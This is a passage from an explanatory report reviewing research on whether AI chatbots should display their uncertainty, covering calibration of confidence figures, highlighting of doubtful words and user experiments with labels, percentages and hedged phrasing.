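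Some of the remaining errors are mistakes that the model repeats every time. Neither comparing repeated answers nor training SpanUQ on them can catch these. If Qwen had written "1901" in all 20 extra answers, the training value for "1901" would have been zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Among the spans with the lowest values, where the repeated answers hardly ever disagreed, people still judged 5.8% to be wrong. The researchers have tested SpanUQ only in English and on models of up to 30 billion parameters, and each model needs its own trained version.

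### Recalibrating on past answers

However, a company can correct confidence figures that are wrong in a predictable way. Weather forecasters and insurers do something similar. Suppose a chatbot gave 1,000 answers a confidence of 90%, and the company finds that 750 were right. The product can then show 75% whenever the model produces 90%. The company can correct every other confidence level the same way, without retraining the model.

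The same correction can be applied to words. Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 choose from phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely", and gave each phrase a probability based on a survey of what people take it to mean. They then replaced each probability with how often GPT-4 was right when it used that phrase on a separate set of questions. On the questions about misconceptions, the calibration error fell from 0.241 to 0.082.

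Recalibration changes the confidence figures without improving their order, so it can't help when right and wrong answers get the same figure. In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a study that used questions from the Chinese nursing licence exam, GPT-4o gave 232 of 237 answers a confidence score of 8 or more, and 165 of those answers were right. Relabelling "8 or more" as "71%" would make the figure accurate on average. But the same figure would appear on nearly every answer, including 67 of the 71 wrong ones, so it would work much like a general warning.

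The other limit is that a correction holds only for questions like those used to compute it. The 1,000 answers at 90% might include 800 about cooking, of which 680 were right, and 200 about drug doses, of which 70 were right. Together that makes 750 right answers, hence the 75% label. If a clinic then uses the same chatbot only for questions about doses, the label will still show 75%, but 35% of the answers will be right.

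Sánchez's results include a similar case. He also gave most of the models a simple quiz on reading charts, where GPT-5.6-sol stated 98% confidence on average and got 97% right. A company that had checked the model on this quiz would have concluded that its figures needed almost no correction. On the financial documents, the same model again stated about 98%, but 83% of its answers were right. If the company had based its corrections on the documents instead, the product would have shown 83% on charts that the model nearly always read correctly. No single table of corrections can fix both, because the model gives the same figure in each case. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues more generally that a model's assessment of itself can be informative on familiar material and get worse when the material changes.

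A company could correct the confidence figures separately for each topic. It would need to recognize the topic of each question and have enough checked answers on that topic. That is feasible for a tool that extracts totals from invoices, where staff can check a few thousand results. But people ask a general chatbot about all kinds of topics, and the company can't tell from most conversations whether the answer was right. It would also have to redo the work for every new model.

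### What a product could show anyway

A percentage shown to users should be well calibrated on whatever subject they bring up. None of the methods above has been shown to achieve this across the range of questions people ask a chatbot. GPT-5.6-sol's percentages would have been poorly calibrated on the first folder of documents. A company therefore has a sound reason not to print percentages on every answer, whatever its other motives.

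Marking only the few most doubtful claims requires much less accuracy. The scores only have to place more of the errors among those claims than chance would, and SpanUQ clearly does this with little computation. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the scores to decide which claims a program should look up or rewrite. A false alarm does little harm there, but in a chatbot it takes up a person's time. They also warn that people may rely too much on unmarked claims. Apart from accuracy, users' reactions to marks that are often wrong could still make the feature fail.

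Inaccuracy is an even weaker excuse for leaving out confidence figures in narrow products, such as the invoice tool, where a company can check the figures against known answers and keep checking them. OpenAI's advice to developers supports this, since it recommends testing confidence thresholds on their own task and doesn't advise against using confidence. That advice is also the closest evidence here to a company's own position. The rest of the case is inferred from researchers' measurements, mostly of open or older models, and the companies may have better or worse figures for their newest ones. On the public evidence, inaccuracy justifies not showing an exact percentage with every answer in a general chatbot, but it doesn't justify showing no indication of confidence.

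## Does marking uncertain words and passages help users?

A product could use rough confidence scores to colour the doubtful parts of an answer without printing any percentages. The colour helps if it makes people reject wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted. It does harm if it also makes them reject right answers, or if they stop checking uncoloured text. Researchers therefore look at both overreliance (accepting wrong answers) and appropriate reliance (accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones). At least five teams have tested such marks on people since 2023. In one experiment, coloured numbers doubled the share of people who made the right decision. In another, coloured words made people agree slightly more often with an AI that was wrong half the time.

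### Coloured numbers in a search tool

The largest benefit appeared in a shopping task. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, had 120 people choose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business. The better SUV had more cargo space for its length, and participants looked up the measurements with a search tool built on GPT-3. One group saw plain text. A second group saw a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. A third group also saw the more probable measurements in green.

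The tool was reliable on the first two pairs of cars. On the third, it often reported far too little cargo space for a large SUV because it gave the figure with the back seats up. Only 26% of the people who saw plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw text marked in red and 58% of those who saw text marked in red and green.

The colours worked by making people search again. On the third pair, people averaged 2.2 searches with plain text, 3.0 with red and 3.6 with both colours. Among participants who had asked for the whole comparison in a single query, 2 of 19 with plain text asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 15 of 31 with colours. On the second pair, where the tool was right, only 5 of 24 people with colours did so, so the colours caused extra work mostly where it was needed.

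People rarely notice such errors on their own. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 93% of people using an ordinary search engine got a similar question right, but only 47% of those using an AI tool did. The two groups rated their results as about equally reliable.

However, the researchers set up the task so that the colours would work well. They gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the third pair. The wrong figures therefore tended to be red, and anyone who searched again got the right ones. In a real product, some wrong figures would stay uncoloured, and a second search might repeat the mistake. Token probabilities also work better for measurements than for prose, because there are few other ways to write "47". The experiment is good evidence that people act on a well-placed warning when they can get a better answer by searching again,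 but it provides little evidence about how often token probabilities would put the warning in the right place.

### Unlikely code and wrong code

The same kind of highlighting did not help programmers. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short Python tasks. Each task came with a flawed suggestion from Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and the programmers had ten minutes to correct it. They did one task with no highlights and one with highlights on every token that Codex had given a probability below about 69%.

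On the remaining task, the highlights marked the tokens that a programmer was likely to change. To find these, the researchers had first given the same suggestions to six other programmers per task, and they marked whatever at least four of the six had edited. Both kinds of highlighting covered about the same amount of code across the three tasks, 205 and 203 characters.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
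|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit of 10 minutes) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added by the programmer | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

With only 30 people, some of these differences may be due to chance. Programmers were clearly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the low-probability ones, but the speed advantage over plain code was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed were not significant. The time limit probably hid part of the effect, because about 70% of programmers ran out of time with plain code or low-probability highlights, compared with 44% with edit-based ones.

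One of the tasks, converting a number to base 7, shows the reason for the difference. Codex's code was nearly right but added an extra "0" to every result. The edit-based display highlighted only that "0", while the low-probability display highlighted correct words such as "class", "if" and "return". As in the television sentence, the low probabilities often reflected a choice, in this case how to organize the program or name a variable.

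The programmers seem to have found the low-probability highlights unhelpful. They left 74% of these tokens unchanged when they were highlighted and 77% when they were not, and one programmer described the highlights as noise and ignored them. The edit-based highlights had a larger effect, with 35% of tokens left unchanged when highlighted and 54% when not. Colour alone hardly changed what people edited, but it made a difference when it marked something that looked worth changing.

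The edit-based display had an unrealistic advantage because it was based on corrections people had already made to the same code. A product would have to predict edits to code that nobody has seen. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a model on records of how users change suggestions, which makers of tools like GitHub Copilot already collect. Such a model would also learn to mark code that users change only for style, and it would not learn to mark mistakes that programmers usually miss.

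### Coloured words in medical answers

In the newest of these experiments, Villavicencio and colleagues compared their three displays with plain answers. Each of the 192 participants answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions using prepared GPT-4o mini answers, four of which were right and four wrong. Participants could open the links in an answer or search the web before deciding. All of them had experience with language models, and none worked in medicine.

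People agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time when its words were shaded by token probability, compared with 67.4% when its answers were plain. Agreement rose by about the same amount whether the AI was right (from 83% to 89%) or wrong (from 52% to 57%). The gains and losses cancelled out, so people's accuracy stayed at about 65%.

This is weak evidence that shading words increases overreliance. Villavicencio and colleagues report only that the difference in agreement is significant at p ≤ 0.05. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (62.6–72.2% for plain answers and 68.2–77.8% for shaded ones), though this doesn't rule out a real difference. The researchers also compared three displays with plain answers on about ten measures each, and among 30 comparisons, one or two would usually pass the 5% threshold by chance. The lack of any gain in accuracy is a safer finding than the rise in agreement.

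If the rise is real, the shading may have reassured people. GPT-4o mini reasoned step by step, which raises the probability it assigns to whatever it concludes, so its wrong conclusions may have had little or no red shading. The researchers also kept answers with overconfident scores, because real products would have them. Some participants used the shading to decide what to check, and others found it distracting.

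A different display, the diagram with a percentage on each argument, made people check less. They opened links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for plain answers, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They didn't agree with the AI any more often, and they were less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues think people treated the diagram as a substitute for outside checking. One participant explained that the AI had already summarized the key information.

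The size of the drop in link clicks is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. Another passage gives the click rates with the diagram as 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, which can't average to 31.8%. The figures for web searches are consistent and make the diagram look less harmful, because most of the searches people skipped would have confirmed a correct answer. With the diagram, people searched on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong, about the same as the overall rate with plain answers, but on only 16% of those it got right.

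The experiment compared three possible products that differed in more than their level of detail. The shading and the diagram also differed in layout and in how the researchers measured uncertainty, so the experiment can't establish whether marking words or marking reasoning steps works better. Villavicencio and colleagues defend the mixture of methods as realistic because each level of detail has its own usual method, and they checked by hand that the displays didn't obviously contradict one another.

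### Less reliance on good and bad advice

People who ignore an AI avoid relying on it too much, but they also lose its good advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured both problems. They had 400 people answer two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The logic advice was wrong half the time.

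One group saw plain advice. A second group saw advice with tokens coloured red if the model had given them a probability below about 37%, and pink if between 37% and 61%. A third group saw plain advice followed by a fixed disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A fourth group saw advice with the direct answer removed, so they had to work it out.

The table covers the logic questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

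| | Plain advice | Coloured words | Fixed disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to helpful advice | 66% | 52% | 71% |
| Switched to unhelpful advice | 56% | 38% | 44% |

Coloured words clearly reduced overreliance. They may also have reduced the use of helpful advice, but that drop could be chance (p = 0.1). Given 100 pieces of helpful advice and 100 of unhelpful advice, people would have made the right choice about 110 times with plain text, 114 times with coloured words and 127 times with the disclaimer. The improvement with coloured words was not statistically significant.

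In the jar task, none of the changes to the advice improved appropriate reliance. Colouring reduced the share of people who fully adopted a helpful estimate from 47% to 30%. It also slowed people down on both tasks. People who saw colours rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw plain text did. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after a bad decision about the advice than after a good one.

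On the logic questions, a fixed disclaimer did better than colours that varied with the text, which weakens the case for replacing general warnings with more precise ones. But each participant saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it. The gain in appropriate reliance was also only just significant (p = 0.04, with no correction for the number of tests), and it didn't appear in the jar task.

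The colours also had little chance to help. Participants weren't allowed to look anything up, so someone who saw a red word in an argument could only think harder about it. The researchers didn't tell participants that the colours came from token probabilities. They also made the advice wrong half the time. A model that argues for an answer someone else has chosen may give that answer a high probability, so the red words may have had little to do with the mistakes.

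### Do people like coloured answers?

Wanting a display is different from making better decisions with it. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 208 IBM employees gave their opinions. They imagined using a chatbot and saw a question, its answer and a source text they could assume was correct. The first experiment used a question about Beyoncé's films, and roughly half of the answer was wrong. The second used a medical question and one about human resources.

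Each person first saw the answer in plain text and then in six other versions. Some coloured everything on a scale from red to green, some coloured only the doubtful parts, and some added a number to each part. The colours showed how well the text agreed with the source, not how confident the model was. In the first experiment, the researchers assigned the scores by hand. In the second, a program compared the altered answer with the correct one to produce the scores.

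People preferred the version that coloured every phrase. In the second experiment, its average rank was 2.6 out of seven, compared with 5.1 for plain text. A number on every word did no better than plain text. Colouring every phrase made the answer seem slightly easier to check in the first experiment, but the second didn't confirm this. People found long answers harder to check with single words coloured than in plain text.

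Trust in the AI also rose, from 2.6 to 3.3 on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and from 2.8 to 3.7 in the second, even though much of the text was wrong. Do and colleagues suggest that most people had already noticed that the answer was poor, and trusted the system more once it marked its own errors. The minority who had thought the answer accurate trusted the system less afterwards. Some of these changes would happen anyway, because people who give an unusually high or low first rating tend to give a more moderate one the second time. A single question about trust also can't separate justified trust in the colours from unjustified trust in the answer.

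These ratings show that people don't necessarily object to seeing uncertainty marked, at least when the marks are accurate. However, the participants had no decision to make and never saw a misleading colour. Bo and colleagues found the opposite preference among participants who did have to make decisions. In the car experiment, the average rating for the search experience was 4.2 out of five with plain text, 3.9 with red and 3.7 with both colours, but differences of that size could be due to chance.

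### Text without a mark

People are used to spell checkers, which underline only mistakes, so they may assume that unmarked text in an AI's answer is correct. Several programmers told Vasconcelos and colleagues that they assumed this about unmarked code. One objected to too much colour on the screen and added, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted."

This assumption can lead to mistakes. A display can't highlight code that the model left out, and the base 7 program also failed to handle one special case. Eight of the 30 programmers removed the extra "0", passed the tests and submitted the program without handling that case. They were spread about evenly over the three displays, so the highlights didn't obviously cause the oversight. The three with edit-based highlights submitted sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes for the two with plain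 code and 9.1 for the three with low-probability highlights. Vasconcelos and colleagues see this as a possible sign of overreliance on the highlights, but the groups are far too small to confirm it.

Zhang and colleagues, who built the SpanUQ system, think unmarked text is most dangerous when a model is confidently wrong, because uncertainty scores are lowest for those errors. They advise designers to say plainly that unmarked text may be wrong, and to avoid visual styles that suggest someone has checked it. Unmarked text can also mean different things in different products. In Gemini's double-check feature, for example, it meant "not enough information".

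The SpanUQ example has 186 errors among 1,000 claims. Checking only the 200 highlighted claims finds 102 of the errors, far more than checking 200 claims at random. But a careful reader who checks 700 claims at random would find about 130. If the highlights persuade this reader to check only the highlighted claims, about 28 more errors get through. Readers who check less than about 55% of the claims at random would find more errors by checking only the highlighted ones. Highlights should therefore help people who now check little, but could harm those who check most claims, unless these careful readers treat the highlights as a place to start.

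None of the five teams tested this directly. The car experiment comes closest, because one group saw reliable figures in green and another saw them without colour. The two groups did about equally well. But both groups saw most of the wrong figures in red, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when a mistake is unmarked or marked green.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ most in what the marks measured and in how easily people could find the right answer.

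| Experiment | What the marks measured | How people could check | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatharioti and colleagues | Probability of single numbers | A second search, which gave correct figures | Twice as many right choices where the tool erred |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Probability of code tokens | Running the code | No benefit |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Edits by other programmers | Running the code | Faster work, no clear change in accuracy |
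| Villavicencio and colleagues | Probability of words | Links and web search | More agreement, same accuracy |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Stated confidence in each argument | Links and web search | Less checking, same accuracy |
| Bo and colleagues | Probability of words | Not allowed | Less overreliance, no clear gain in appropriate reliance |
| Do and colleagues | Agreement with a source text | Source beside the answer | Not measured |

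Marks were most helpful when they fell on a mistake, as the red measurements and the edit-based highlights usually did. Three teams coloured ordinary text or code by token probability, and none found a clear improvement in people's decisions. Many of the colours may reflect a choice of wording rather than a likely mistake, which would explain this result.

Even a well-placed mark helps only if the reader can act on it. In the car experiment, a second search took moments and gave the right answer. The medical questions were much harder to check, even with links and a search engine. One participant said they had checked carefully on the web and felt very confident, but they got only half the questions right. A warning can make such a person more cautious without making them more accurate.

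Showing sources alongside highlights may therefore help. *PaperTrail* (2026), a paper on an interface that connects an AI's claims to evidence, cites earlier research in which verifiable sources reduced overreliance on wrong answers and supported the use of right ones. In the published version of the car study, *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti and colleagues report that people who saw colours were more likely to complain that the tool gave no sources. The colours had made them want to check the answers, but they could only do so by searching again.

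### What a company could conclude

A company would have good evidence for choosing not to colour every improbable word in its chatbot or coding assistant. The colours often mark the wrong words, and Bo and colleagues found that they can make a product less popular. A company could also reasonably worry that people would check less, as they did with the diagram of arguments.

The same experiments give much less support for rejecting all highlighting. Highlighting is most worth trying where a mistake has a clear location and the user can check it quickly, such as a measurement, a date or a total copied from an invoice. A product could mark a few such items and put the source or a search button beside each one. None of the five teams tested exactly this combination.

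The experiments also used models that are now old (GPT-3, Codex, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini). Highlights from a system like SpanUQ might fall on mistakes more often than highlights based on token probabilities. But newer models make fewer mistakes on many tasks, which could make highlights harder to use well. In the medical experiment, half the answers participants saw were wrong. If only one answer in 50 were wrong, most highlights could be false alarms, and people might start to ignore them. The experiments lasted an hour at most, which is too short to show whether that would happen.

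Companies are well placed to answer these questions, because they can show highlights to some users for months and compare their behaviour with other users'. Microsoft researchers took part in two of the five projects and IBM researchers ran another, so the idea isn't new to the industry. But all five teams used purpose-built interfaces or prepared answers rather than a product on the market. Their results are a fair reason for a company to test highlights before releasing them, but they aren't evidence that highlights would fail the test.

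## Do labels, percentages and hedged wording work better?

A company could put one label or percentage under the whole answer, or have the model begin with "I'm not sure, but". These are easier to build and to read than highlights on doubtful words.

The largest test of labels, percentages and hedged wording is *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026). It drew on interviews with eight people, a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users and an experiment with 5,151 participants. Four of its six authors did the work at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

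### One label under one answer

In the survey, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot isn't confident about health or medical advice. For legal questions, 77% said so, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes and 42% for games and role-play. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer. People may not think of asking, or may not believe the reply. They may also care less than their answers suggest, since it takes no effort to call something important in a survey.

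In the experiment, each participant studied one screenshot of a phone chat for at least 30 seconds. The user in the chat asked how to care for a snake plant, how fast a 2 kg block accelerates under 4 newtons of force, or what dose of labetalol to take for high blood pressure. Some participants saw a right answer and others a wrong one. In the wrong answers, the plant needed watering every day, the acceleration was four times too high, and the starting dose was 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

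One group saw only the answer. The other five groups also saw one of these:

- a small label marking high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of the sources
- source icons plus wording that expressed confidence or doubt, such as a suggestion to double-check because few sources gave the same instructions

Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was right, and rated it again. Both right and wrong answers appeared with high-confidence and low-confidence labels. The experiment therefore measured how people react to a label, but couldn't show whether an accurate label would help them.

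People rated the accuracy of answers arbitrarily labelled high-confidence at 3.77 out of five on average, and those labelled low-confidence at 3.62. On this scale, 3 meant "partially accurate" and 4 meant "mostly accurate", so people leaned towards "mostly accurate" even when the label warned of low confidence. The same participants also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62, so the label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, and both effects were small.

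Percentages drew slightly less initial trust than small labels or source icons, even though most of the interviewees had preferred percentages as more exact. One explanation is that readers who see "high confidence" imagine a figure above 85%. One interviewee wanted 100% for a question about his health. Many of the answers were wrong, so less trust isn't necessarily worse for the user. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, a bar with one percentage for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers but didn't make them agree with the AI more often.

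On perceived accuracy, trust and overall impression, the displays often did no better or worse than no display. People rated the medical answers lower whichever display they saw. The gap in perceived accuracy between high and low confidence didn't differ significantly among the three topics, although Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence displays worked less well on the medical question. That would be a problem, because health is where people most want them.

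Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer had a significant effect on their trust. On the five-point scale, trust rose by 0.45 after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. It fell most when the wrong answer had come with high confidence. One interviewee had predicted that a confident mistake would make him very angry and he would probably stop using AI. The measured difference was much milder, and part of it may reflect the higher initial ratings that high confidence had produced.

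The results most relevant to a company's commercial interests are in an appendix. Willingness to use the chatbot averaged 3.58 out of five after a right answer and 1.76 after a wrong one. Willingness to recommend it averaged 3.32 and 1.60. The type of display had no significant effect on either. This is some evidence against the idea that showing confidence drives people away, but the researchers asked both questions only after revealing the right answer, when the displays no longer affected trust either. The appendix also compares types of display rather than high with low confidence, so it can't show whether users would leave a chatbot that often admitted low confidence.

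### What does "85% confident" mean?

The interviewees disagreed about what a confidence percentage measures. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or as how closely the answer followed its source. One woman thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the same interview.

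What readers do with a percentage depends on what they think it measures. Suppose an answer contains 20 facts and is labelled 85%. If the figure is the chance that the whole answer is right, all 20 facts may well be correct. If it is the share of facts that are correct, three are wrong and the reader should look for them. If it measures faithfulness to a source, an answer copied from a bad website could score 100%. A reader who thinks the chatbot has already checked everything has no reason to look for errors.

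A sample of eight people aged 16 to 29 can't show how common each reading is, but a study of weather forecasts used a broader one. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that phrase meant. Meteorologists mean that it rains on three out of ten days with conditions like today's. New York was the only city where a majority gave this meaning. In the European cities, the most common reading was that it would rain for 30% of the time, followed by rain in 30% of the area. Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend naming the class of events that the probability refers to.

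A chatbot could explain a confidence label with a sentence such as "Of 100 answers with this label, about 85 are right". That would rule out most misreadings, but the company would first need to check many similar answers, which is difficult for a general chatbot. It would also be making a claim that outsiders could test. Using words instead of numbers wouldn't prevent misreadings, because people differ widely in what they take "very confident" to mean.

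### "I'm not sure, but..."

An AI product can also include hedged wording in its answers, which adds no new element to the screen. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a study by a team mostly from Microsoft, tested this on 404 people. Each answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in 2023, and four of the eight were wrong.

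One group saw the answers without hedges. For a second group, half the answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For a third, half began with an impersonal phrase like "It's not clear, but it seems like". The answers were otherwise identical.

| | No hedges | "I'm not sure, but" | "It's not clear, but" | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
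| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

Adding "I'm not sure" to the AI's answers made people agree with it less often and answer more questions correctly. Nearly all of the gain came from questions the AI got wrong. People used its right answers no less well, at least on average, which is a better result than in most of the highlighting experiments.

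Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge carried no information about the answer it came with. Hedging could still help because people were trusting an AI that was wrong half the time, so almost any extra caution was useful. First-person hedges seem to have made people more cautious about the unhedged answers too. When the AI was wrong, people who saw these hedges were right 52% of the time if its answer was hedged and 44% if it wasn't, compared with 33% in the group that saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges may instead have made the unhedged answers look safe by comparison, since people were right on only 33% of the unhedged mistakes, the same as with no hedges.

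Impersonal wording had smaller effects than first-person wording on overall agreement and accuracy, and neither effect was statistically significant. But the two kinds of hedge didn't differ significantly on these measures, so the advantage of "I'm not sure" is tentative. Asked why the AI had expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group mentioned limitations of the AI, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information. This could explain the advantage, since someone who reads "It's not clear" as a comment on the state of medicine has little reason to doubt the AI's other answers.

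The first-person hedges helped users most, but they also made people less keen to use the system, which the impersonal ones did not. One participant called the AI "very non-committal" and didn't feel able to trust it. Warren and colleagues found that their displays had no such effect, but their participants had seen one answer and knew whether it was right. Kim's study was closer to the experience of using a chatbot that hedges often, because participants had seen eight answers, four of them hedged, and gave their ratings before the researchers told them that some had been wrong.

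First-person hedges would probably help less with a better AI. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten, and people had reacted to its right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment, the hedges would have raised their accuracy from about 83% to 86%, compared with a nine-point gain in the experiment. People without the AI, who did best in the experiment, would have come last with 77%.

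### Matching the words to the model's confidence

Hedges should be more useful when the model's own figures show low confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) estimated the size of this benefit. In its main experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and judged how likely the answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence.

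People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how accurate the models were. They also struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones, rating a right answer above a wrong one only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking the answers by the models' token probabilities put the right one higher 75–78% of the time. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' mistakes, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

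The researchers then had the models write explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", at three different lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, its short ones 34, and the versions with only the answer and the hedge about nine. People's estimates of how likely the answer was to be right followed the wording closely. Longer explanations also raised those estimates, but didn't make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So a chatbot that opens with a hedge and then writes five paragraphs may undo part of the hedge's effect. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that long answers also leave users to work out which of the uncertain parts matter for their task.

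To test the effect of matching wording to the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the estimates where the two happened to match. For GPT-3.5, the matching wording was "not sure" up to a probability of 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's calibration error, ordinary explanations | 26.4 points | 29.1 points | 16.5 points |
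| People's calibration error, matched wording | 15.0 points | 22.5 points | 11.1 points |
| Right answer rated above wrong one, ordinary explanations | 58.9% | 60.2% | 59.3% |
| Right answer rated above wrong one, matched wording | 69.4% | 65.2% | 68.9% |
| Right answer rated above wrong one, by token probability | 75.1% | 74.6% | 78.1% |

Three short phrases recovered a good part of the lost information in a simulation, but no participant used a chatbot whose wording consistently followed its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues also picked the cut-offs that gave the best results on their own data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the improvement over ordinary explanations was smaller, with a calibration error of 20.3 points and people ranking the right answer higher 64.9% of the time.

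Asking a model to sound unsure can also change what it writes. In one example about two colliding carts, GPT-3.5 had chosen the right answer, A. When told to explain briefly why it was not sure, it ended by saying the correct answer was D. A company would need to add the hedge without changing the answer, as Kim and colleagues did by editing only the opening words.

Knowing which answers to doubt didn't help people find better ones. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves, choosing the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording didn't change their accuracy. They could use only the explanation and their own knowledge, whereas Kim's participants could search the web.

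The method also depends on a good measure of the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues used models that hadn't reasoned first, and measured the probability they assigned to a single answer letter, or to "true" when judging a short answer. For a reasoning model, a company would need another measure, such as agreement among repeated answers. The hedges that models write unprompted aren't yet reliable enough, as Tao and colleagues found with GPT-5-mini.

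User tests could even discourage a company from matching the uncertainty its AI expresses to the AI's accuracy. In a study built on the word game Codenames, Xu, Song and Lee found that medium uncertainty did better than high or low uncertainty on every measure, whatever the AI's accuracy. A company that based its wording on such results might express the same medium uncertainty in every answer, like a general warning.

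### Use over months

Warren's participants finished in about six minutes on average, and half of Kim's finished within about 20. Over months, people might learn how far to trust a label, stop noticing it, or move to a chatbot that sounds more certain. A single-session experiment can't show which of these would happen.

To learn how reliable a chatbot is, people need to find out when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions about science, logic and probability with an AI. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust an AI with a good record 67% of the time and one with a bad record 21% of the time. Without that feedback, a consistently wrong AI persuaded people 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%, but the researchers treat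 the two as equally persuasive.

People get much less feedback in everyday use. The 192 users in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) often checked answers that mattered to their work or lives, but typically accepted answers to minor questions without checking. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed people in three waves, reports that their trust in AI grew beyond their ability to verify its work. So everyday users may seldom get the feedback that wiped out the effect of the displays in Warren's experiment, and a label's small initial effect could last longer.

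People can learn to use percentages very well when the percentages are informative and feedback is constant. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 answers in a row from a simulated AI, each with a confidence figure. Participants bet up to ten cents on whether each answer was right, then found out. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers. The AI was right 70% of the time, with confidence between 45% and 85% on right answers and between 20% and 55% on wrong ones. People judged 89% of the answers correctly, close to the roughly 91% they would have achieved with the best possible rule, which was to accept every answer above 45%. Real confidence figures don't separate right answers from wrong ones nearly so well.

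A second group saw five confident mistakes in a row after the tenth answer. Their average bet was 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the first group, and they judged only 78% of the answers correctly. In a third group, the AI gave five right answers with low confidence, and bets fell much less. Warren and colleagues suggest that companies should make confidence displays cautious, because confident mistakes do more damage to trust. The betting results support their claim about trust, but underconfidence also reduced earnings. After the disruption, people earned 4.2 cents per answer in the underconfident group and 4.0 cents in the overconfident one, compared with 5.2 cents when the confidence figures had been accurate throughout.

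In a further test, a single confident mistake had no clear effect on the bets. Three lowered them, and bets were no higher near the end than soon after the mistakes. But the sequence took less than seven minutes on average, and participants learned of every mistake immediately. With a chatbot, three confident mistakes might be weeks apart, and the user might notice only one.

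## Do users and benchmarks reward confident answers?

Companies shape a model partly around the answers people prefer and partly around its test scores. If people rate hedged answers lower, or tests give no credit for "I don't know", a chatbot can stop expressing doubt without anyone at the company deciding that it should. The evidence on people's preferences comes mostly from models and training data from 2023 and 2024, while the evidence on tests is newer and includes OpenAI's account of how scoring rules encourage guessing.

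### How raters' choices reach a model

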